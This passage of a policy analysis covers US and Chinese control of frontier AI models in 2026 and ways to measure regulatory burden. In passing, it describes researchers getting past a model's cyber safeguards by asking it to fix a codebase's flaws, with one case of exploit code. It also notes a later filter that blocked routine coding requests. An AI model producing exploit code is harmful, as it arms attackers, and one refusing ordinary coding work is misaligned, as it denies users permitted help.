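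- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create these powers without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

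Any of the three would give a regulator explicit authority to stop a frontier model, which no US state law does.

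## Government action outside legislation

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used existing export-control powers to take two frontier models off the market in a single evening. No legislature voted on the action, so counts of bills and laws do not include it.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, after weeks of infighting among officials over how mandatory its testing programme should be. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

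The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for reviewing those models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials would choose together.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. But it leaves the agencies' existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

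### Two models switched off

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was released only to selected organisations.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that, "until further notice", the company would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

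The ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets the department notify a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department can send this notice, known as an "is informed"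 letter, to a single company in confidence.

These powers may not have reached as far as the letter did. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulation was an odd choice because it concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while the letter covered every foreigner. It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since customers use these models over the internet and the weights stay on servers the company controls. Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than wait for a court to decide.

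The dispute began when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to the administration, Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It adds that the flaws Anthropic had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. By 30 June, however, Anthropic had told the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

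### The terms for switching them back on

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the list at around 100 organisations. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable remained unavailable.

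Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

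The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to models before release, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned with a new filter that blocked the behaviour in Amazon's report and passed blocked requests to an older model. For a time, the filter also blocked some routine coding and debugging requests.

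The letter was a binding constraint, because Anthropic would not otherwise have withdrawn a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people. The new filter is weaker evidence of constraint, because Anthropic had already planned to look for successful attacks on its safeguards and shut them down. It might well have blocked this one anyway, though perhaps less broadly. The commitments on future models may matter more than either, since they outlast the 18 days.

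### OpenAI's staggered release

In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that the government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like".

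OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June with about 20 customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent the names of potential customers to officials, who gave feedback. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The administration approved a general release on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release began. Chief executive Sam Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had taken part, according to Quartz (2026).

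OpenAI called its participation voluntary, and no legal order is publicly known. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but that cooperating was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Anthropic letter as a reminder that the government can command what companies offer voluntarily.

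Some of the 13 days may reflect OpenAI's own caution. OpenAI wrote that it chose a phased release partly because it was uncertain about the model's abilities, and it planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch. Caution is a much weaker explanation for the government's say over individual customers.

Officials focused on what customers might do with the model. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, went on general sale during the Hugging Face attack. Approving a model for sale therefore gave little assurance about how safely its developer was running models in its own tests.

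### An unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but kept it private. The order classifies the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

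Officials briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 4 August, and those present agreed to the arrangement (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). People briefed on the meetings described its contents to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two conditions. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A mix of officials, rather than one agency, carries out the review.

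During the review, which could last up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. This would go further than SB 53's requirement to report on internal use. But the framework is voluntary, so a developer could presumably avoid the limits by not submitting the model.

It is hard to tell how reviews have gone since August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. Semafor had reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so GPT-5.6 is the best public guide to how a review works. Anthropic released newer versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November,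 but it is not clear from the release date whether officials reviewed them quickly, whether Anthropic changed anything at their request, or whether it submitted them at all.

The secrecy may also favour the largest companies. Some smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework.

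### Security measure or informal licence

The administration argues that the most capable models could help the military intelligence services of China, Russia and other countries. CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. If a model can find and exploit flaws in critical networks, waiting for Congress to pass a law would be reckless. Classifying the test itself also has a plausible justification, because attackers could learn from it which abilities to look for. That justification is much weaker for the rest of the framework, such as who conducts a review and how a developer can challenge the result.

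People across the political spectrum have criticised how the government is using its power. Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who also criticised state AI bills, described an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a backdoor licensing regime built from older legal powers. A company that officials turn down has no published criteria to cite and no appeal process.

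Adam Thierer, who had cited a thousand state bills as a reason for a moratorium, told Nolan that the federal arrangement looked likely to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. Representative Lori Trahan complained that appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, according to AP (2026). Thierer favours light regulation, while Trahan's FRONTIER Act would give that job to a civilian agency.

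Some observers suspected that the June letter was a punishment. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Ball wrote that he couldn't tell whether the letter was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests a broader worry about models at this level, which makes punishment less convincing as the whole explanation. But OpenAI received a request and time to negotiate, while Anthropic received an order on a Friday evening. Fable was already on sale, which may account for part of the difference.

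The technical evidence is also in dispute. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis. Officials may have had other information, but outsiders can't judge whether the order was an overreaction without seeing it.

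Anthropic's objection was narrower than most of these. It argued that a minor flaw in a model's safeguards should not trigger a recall, and that applying that standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. But it also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Despite the June confrontation, then, the company and its critics in Congress both accept that someone should be able to stop a model, and they disagree mainly about the procedure and the evidence it should require.

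### Chips and remote access to them

Export controls on chips can restrict AI development before a model is trained. A developer that can't get enough computing power can't train a frontier model, whatever the law requires of finished models. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China.

The department has tightened these controls by letter as well as by published rule. In April 2025, it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for chips it could no longer sell there. In July, Nvidia said officials had assured it that licences would be granted. As with Fable, the government acted suddenly, at great cost to one company, and changed course within months.

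Chinese developers could get around the controls by renting chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to these overseas chips (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

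Few sources on AI regulation estimate how much a rule would slow a frontier developer, so this estimate is valuable even though it is rough. It describes a complete loss of access, but the rule requires licences, which the department could grant. People close to a Chinese developer might also exaggerate the harm to soften the policy. If the harm is even half what they claim, the rule constrains Moonshot far more than a duty to publish a safety framework would. It does little to restrain American developers, which may benefit from a slower rival.

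### China's registration system

China's government controls the release of AI services through a registration system. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots.

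The company first assesses its own service, then sends the results, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials check the material and try out the model before the national office completes the registration.

The 2024 standard for these assessments, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets numerical thresholds:

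| What the company checks | Minimum check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 random items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 random questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 random questions from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 random questions from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

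The standard lists 31 risks, including discrimination, breaches of commercial ethics, privacy violations and content that violates "core socialist values". Most concern the text a service generates, so the assessment is better evidence of control over speech than of control over cyberattacks or models that escape their developers.

China's regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. Each had to pass a check before launch that no US statute requires, yet the AI Index counts only one AI law in China. The number of registered services reflects only approvals, so it doesn't measure how strict the rules are. It omits rejected applications, changes that companies made to win approval, and products that nobody tried to register. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not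 cover an internal model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Where these actions appear in the counts

| Action | Legal form | Could the company refuse? | How long it lasted | Would the usual counts include it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review order, 2 June 2026 | Executive order | Yes | Still in place | Yes, in the AI Index's federal regulations |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Letter to one company | No | 18 days | No |
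| GPT-5.6 | Request to one company | Formally, yes | 13 days of limited release | No |
| Remote access to chips | Interim final rule | No | In force since 19 November 2026 | Probably, in the AI Index's federal regulations |
| Chinese registration | Rules issued by ministries | No | In force since August 2023 | Not in the AI Index's ranking of laws |

The AI Index's search of the Federal Register would count the June order as a regulation, even though it creates a voluntary programme and disclaims any licensing power. The search would miss the letter that imposed a licence requirement, because the letter was not published in the Federal Register. State bill trackers would miss all five actions. The Troutman enforcement tracker would miss them too, because it follows state attorneys general and privacy regulators.

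Governance indices also miss some government action outside legislation. The June order might raise the United States' score in a future edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, but the index has no obvious way to score a confidential letter.

### Strong, brief and hard to predict

The same features made the Fable letter powerful and unpredictable. Lutnick could issue it without a vote, a public hearing or a published finding of danger. The threat of criminal penalties left Anthropic little choice but to comply that evening, even if it thought it could win in court. Because there were no published criteria, Anthropic could not have known in advance that this flaw would lead to a shutdown, and its competitors could not tell afterwards what would count as safe enough.

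The same discretion helps explain why the shutdown was short. Lutnick could withdraw the controls as soon as Anthropic accepted terms he liked, whereas legislators would have needed months to pass or repeal a statute with the same effect. He had reasons to hurry, because cybersecurity teams in the United States and allied countries had lost a tool they used, and some European lawmakers were calling the power a "kill switch" and a reason to depend less on American AI. China's system shows that action by officials can also be lasting and fairly predictable if they publish the thresholds and apply them to everyone.

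A temporary order can influence companies long after it ends. Suppose a developer believes there is a one in ten chance of a three-week shutdown after its next launch. The expected loss is only about two days of sales, but a shutdown could also drive away business customers who need a reliable service. Showing officials the model beforehand would take little effort and could reduce the risk. The developer might also delay the launch, add safeguards or drop a feature, even if the government never issues another order.

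A public log of these events could still be useful. For each one, it could list the models affected, the legal authority used, the notice given, the length of the restriction and the conditions for lifting it. The log would show that the US government can stop a frontier model under existing law, and researchers could use it to check whether officials treat similar companies alike.

But the log would give only a minimum count of interventions. The public learned of the Fable letter because Anthropic had to explain why a popular product was no longer available. A letter about an unreleased model could remain confidential, and a private phone call might leave no document. A year with no entries would be particularly hard to interpret, because officials might have stopped intervening or developers might have started clearing every release with them in advance.

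## Measuring regulation by legal text, firm surveys and costs

Economists tried to measure the burden of regulation in other industries long before legislators wrote AI laws. Some count words of obligation, such as "must", in legal texts. Others ask firms what compliance involved, or estimate how strict the rules are from costs and outcomes. Researchers could try all of these methods on frontier AI, but they are poorly suited to an industry with so few companies.

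### Words of obligation

*RegData* (Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin, 2014) counts how often "shall", "must", "may not", "prohibited" and "required" appear in US federal regulations. It counts each occurrence as a restriction, because regulators typically use these words to limit what people may legally do. The database comes from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University whose scholars mostly favour lighter regulation. Readers who don't share that view can still use the count, because anyone can repeat it.

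The two economists searched the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the rules in effect. They avoided the Federal Register because it also carries proposed rules, notices of meetings and sometimes hundreds of blank pages. A count based on the Code can also fall when an agency repeals a rule. Stanford HAI's count of federal AI regulations relies on the Register and adds up new documents, so repeals don't reduce it.

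RegData also estimates how relevant each part of the Code is to each industry. The original version turned official industry descriptions into search terms, such as "insurer" for finance and insurance, and divided the number of matches by the number of words. Later versions use machine learning, according to QuantGov's *The History of RegData*. As QuantGov's *RegData 4.1 User Guide* explains, the two measures can then be combined. In simple form:

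restrictions on an industry = sum over all parts of (restrictions in the part × relevance of the part to the industry)

A part with 200 restrictions and a relevance of 0.3 to banking would add 60 to banking's total.

The federal total rose roughly 20%, from about 830,000 restrictions in 1997 to 1 million in 2012, while the number of words rose 37%. Across the Code's broad subject titles, restriction and word counts had a correlation of 0.94, so much of what the restriction count measures may be the length of the text. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin call it an open question whether restrictions are the better measure.

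### Eighty-three restrictions in SB 53

The text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the five strings 83 times.

| String and use | Count |
|---|---|
| "Shall", placing a duty on a developer | 18 |
| "Shall", telling state agencies to report, review or recommend | 17 |
| "Shall", in the plan for a public computing cluster | 12 |
| "Shall", elsewhere, as in titles, penalties and court procedure | 21 |
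| "Required" | 12 |
| "Prohibited" | 3 |
| "Must" or "may not" | 0 |

Only 18 of the 83 restrictions, or 22%, put a duty on a developer. None of the 12 uses of "required" creates a new duty. Most refer to a duty set out elsewhere, and two occur in the phrase "encouraged, but not required". The plan for the computing cluster has 12 uses of "shall" but takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

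The count also gives every restriction the same weight. SB 53's central duty, to write, publish and follow a safety framework, scores one point, as does the sentence that names the act. A law that said only "No person shall train a frontier model" would also score one point, although it would constrain developers far more than all of SB 53.

Montana Legislature's *An Act Creating the Crime of Disclosing Explicit Synthetic Media* (2025), a deepfake law, shows the opposite error. It bans knowingly disclosing such material without consent, but the ban is worded "A person commits the offense" and uses none of the five strings, so it scores zero. Criminal statutes often say that an offender "shall be" fined or imprisoned, and in those cases a count would register the penalty but miss the prohibition.

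Errors like these may partly cancel out across a million restrictions, but they can't in a single act. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin checked their totals against known episodes of regulation and deregulation. That is a sensible test for a whole industry over many years, but it gives little reason to trust the score of one AI law.

RegData would not include SB 53, because SB 53 is a statute and both the federal and state versions of RegData cover agency rules. The Mercatus Center builds the state version from state administrative codes. The industry classification RegData uses also has no category for AI developers, so software would have to place them among publishers, data processing firms or other information services. SB 53 repeatedly requires developers to "publish" documents, so a crude word match could assign it to the publishing industry.

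### Rules on paper and firms' experience

Counting legal text doesn't measure whether anyone follows it. The best-known test of the gap between written rules and compliance comes from the World Bank, which for years ran two separate surveys of business regulation.

For the World Bank's Doing Business project, between one and four lawyers or accountants in each country estimated how long an imaginary standard firm would need to comply with the formal rules (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019, *Doing business in a deals world*). The firm was domestically owned, had 10 to 50 employees and operated in the largest city. The Bank's Enterprise Surveys instead asked managers of real firms how long they had waited. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the estimated and reported times for operating licences, construction permits and imports.

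Doing Business gave a much longer time for getting a construction permit than firms reported. The medians were 177 days in Doing Business and 30 days in the firm surveys, according to LIRNEasia's summary of the paper, *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015). An earlier version, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2010), covered over 100 countries and reported a legal median of 210 days and an average of 59 days among firms.

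Firms in the same country also had very different experiences. In India in 2014, the rules implied a wait of about 180 days for a construction permit. Firms reported an average of 33 days, but some waited a single day and others a year. Stricter rules mainly affected the firms that waited longest. In a country where the rules implied 601 days rather than 77, the predicted wait was less than three days longer for a relatively fast firm but 130 days longer for a slow one.

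Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that strict rules and weak enforcement allow "deals", in which the outcome depends on a firm's connections, bribes or intermediaries. Kar and colleagues found that in countries with very weak governments, more firms got permits quickly where rules were stricter, which suggests less compliance. Part of the gap between the experts' estimates and the waits firms reported may arise because the surveys left out firms that gave up before getting a permit, and because real projects may be simpler than the experts' standard one. But these factors are unlikely to account for a difference of five months.

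New York City's hiring law seems to fit this pattern, since few employers published the audits it requires. Frontier AI may not fit it, because when officials switched off Anthropic's models in June 2026, the constraint was much heavier than any published rule on frontier models implied. An expert who estimated the burden from statutes would have guessed too high for New York's employers and too low for Anthropic. Anthropic got its models back through what can fairly be called a "deal", since it negotiated terms that no statute set out.

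### The end of Doing Business

The World Bank discontinued Doing Business in September 2021 after staff had altered its data. It said that trust in its research was vital (World Bank, 2021). *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by outside lawyers, examined improper changes to the figures for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. China had been due to fall from 78th to 85th in the 2018 edition. According to *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (Conversable Economist, 2021), Bank leaders worried that China might cut its financial commitments and pressed the researchers to find another way of calculating the result, and China kept 78th place.

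The World Bank's *Final Report EPR Doing Business*, written by outside reviewers, argues that publishing the indicators improves debate, but that combining them to rank countries invites interference. According to the Bank's *General Methodology*, B-READY, the replacement for Doing Business, collects both legal rules and evidence of practice, including surveys of firms. An AI index could likewise record each duty and, separately, what developers did about it, though developers would have to answer its questions.

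### How strict is a rule?

Environmental economists have long needed a measure of how strict regulations are, so they can study whether strict rules drive away investment or jobs. Brunel and Levinson (2016), in *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations*, argue that the main difficulties are conceptual, so collecting more data won't remove them. They name four: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

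Regulation is multidimensional. A country can be strict on air pollution and lax on water, and no single number describes both. Frontier AI rules differ at least as much. Illinois will require outside audits, the EU can impose much larger fines than any US state, and the US Commerce Department can stop a release without requiring an audit. Which is strictest depends on what a researcher wants to know.

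Simultaneity means that cause and effect run both ways. A government may tighten its rules because its factories pollute heavily, or relax them to attract investment. A simple comparison might then suggest that strict rules cause dirty air. California has a frontier AI law partly because frontier developers are there, so a comparison of states could make it look as if such laws attract developers.

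Companies also influence legislators. SB 53's findings acknowledge that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but add that not all of their reporting was consistent or sufficient. If companies' conduct closely matches the law, they may have obeyed it, or legislators may have copied what the companies were already doing.

A state full of steel mills will have higher compliance costs than a state full of offices, even under identical rules. *An Industry-Adjusted Index of State Environmental Compliance Costs* (Levinson 1999) adjusted for this for 1977 to 1994 and found that the mix of industries played a large part in states' costs. The error from using unadjusted costs to measure how strict a state's rules are would be extreme for frontier AI, because most states have no frontier developer and therefore almost no compliance spending.

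Capital vintage is the age of equipment. Environmental rules often treat new plants more strictly than old ones, so a firm's burden depends on when it built its plants. SB 53 has a mild version of this effect. A developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, so one that releases models every month must publish more reports than one that releases a model each year.

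An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, proposed measuring strictness from emissions, separately for each pollutant. Frontier AI has no comparable quantity that outsiders can monitor. Safety incidents come closest, but the public mostly learns of them from the developers, which may not disclose them all. California alleges that OpenAI did not. A stricter reporting law could also make a developer's record look worse by revealing more incidents.

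An index can still be useful despite these objections. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* describes an index covering most OECD members from the 1990s to 2012. Its scores correlated fairly strongly with firms' perceptions of strictness and with measures based on environmental outcomes. This supports the method, but the evidence comes from about two decades of data on many countries with broadly comparable policies. A similar index of frontier AI rules would cover only a few jurisdictions, and the oldest of the main statutory duties began only in August 2025.

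### Rating AI oversight

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) asked the same six questions about six arrangements for overseeing AI or a comparable technology: sentencing software in US courts, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices, the EU AI Act, nuclear inspections, the UK's AI Safety Institute, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. Rost rated each of the 36 answers strong, adequate, strained or failing, and did not combine the ratings into a single total.

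One question is whether outside bodies have enough authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system, which is close to the idea of a binding constraint. Another, on accountability, is whether an independent body can obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences. Rost rated the FDA "strong" on accountability because it reviews devices before sale and can order recalls or withdraw authorisation. Rost rated sentencing software only "strained", partly because its makers can keep their methods secret.

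This is more informative than counting the documents behind each arrangement, but the ratings are one person's judgment. Rost, of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Oregon, also designed the framework and so has an interest in showing that it works. Rost acknowledges both problems and offers the patterns as hypotheses for other raters to test. The paper leaves out China because Rost could not read the Chinese regulations. It also can't show whether oversight at the frontier is weak because the models are too capable for overseers to evaluate or because the companies designed weak commitments for themselves.

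### What compliance costs a developer

Cost seems to be a more direct measure of constraint. In principle, a rule's cost is the amount by which it reduces the developer's profit. If the developer would have done the same thing anyway, the rule costs nothing beyond paperwork and doesn't bind.

Nobody observes the profit a firm would have made without the rule. A developer might report what it spends on its safety framework team, but several developers had such frameworks before SB 53, and most of that spending would continue if California repealed the law. Counting all of it would greatly overstate the law's cost.

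Leaving out delays would create a bigger error in the other direction. Suppose a developer hires 20 people to comply with a law, at $500,000 each, which costs $10 million a year. If the law also delays by one month a product that would bring in $5 billion a year, the developer loses or postpones more than $400 million in sales. An estimate based on staff and legal fees would miss almost all of the burden.

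The people who produce cost estimates usually have something to gain from them. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, calculated its own loss from the 2025 licence requirement, though it risks penalties if it misstates its accounts. The same caution applies to the unnamed sources on Moonshot's delays. Colorado's Judicial Department was asking for a budget when it estimated the staff it would need under the state's AI Act.

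Support for a law can also bias a company's estimate of the burden, because a company that has backed a law has some reason to make compliance sound easy. Anthropic, which has to comply with SB 53, endorsed the act and praised it for leaving developers flexibility and exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens. A survey of developers would therefore be more useful if it asked about particular decisions rather than the burden in general, such as which release a company delayed, for how many days, and whether it would drop a given test if the law were repealed.

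### Why a few companies make statistics weak

SB 53's heavier duties apply to roughly five to eight companies. A survey that all of them answered would have no sampling error, but researchers would still struggle to work out what the law had caused.

If a law applied to three of six similar developers, chosen at random, the best possible evidence that it worked would be that each of those three improved its testing more than any of the other three did. Even that result would occur by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Real laws are harder to study because legislators don't choose companies at random. SB 53 applies to the largest developers, which also have the most customers, the most publicity and the most to lose from an accident.

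Between January and August 2026, SB 53 took effect, the Commerce Department shut down two models, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the EU gained the power to enforce its rules. Each of these events could have made the same companies more cautious, and there are too few companies to separate the effects.

Averages would also be misleading. If one of six developers reported an 18-day shutdown and the others reported none, the average would be three days, even though no developer had a three-day shutdown. Researchers could hardly promise anonymity either, because anyone who followed the news would know which company had reported the shutdown.

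A detailed record of one decision avoids some of these problems. It would set out what the company planned beforehand, what officials demanded and when, what the company then did, and whether it resumed its plan when the demand ended. Fable disappeared on the evening of the government's letter and returned the day after the controls ended, so other explanations are unlikely. Dates can also be evidence against a claim of constraint. For example, OpenAI announced its safeguards before California served its subpoena.

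Case records are also biased, because the public hears mostly about dramatic cases. A test that a company kept because its lawyers insisted would leave no public trace. A researcher would need draft policies, launch schedules or employee testimony to find it.

SB 53 should preserve some of this evidence. Developers that redact a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, and the act protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general. But those reports are exempt from California's public records law, as are the summaries of risk from internal use. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the staff reports each year. Because the act covers so few companies, making that account anonymous may require removing most of the detail that would show what the law changed.
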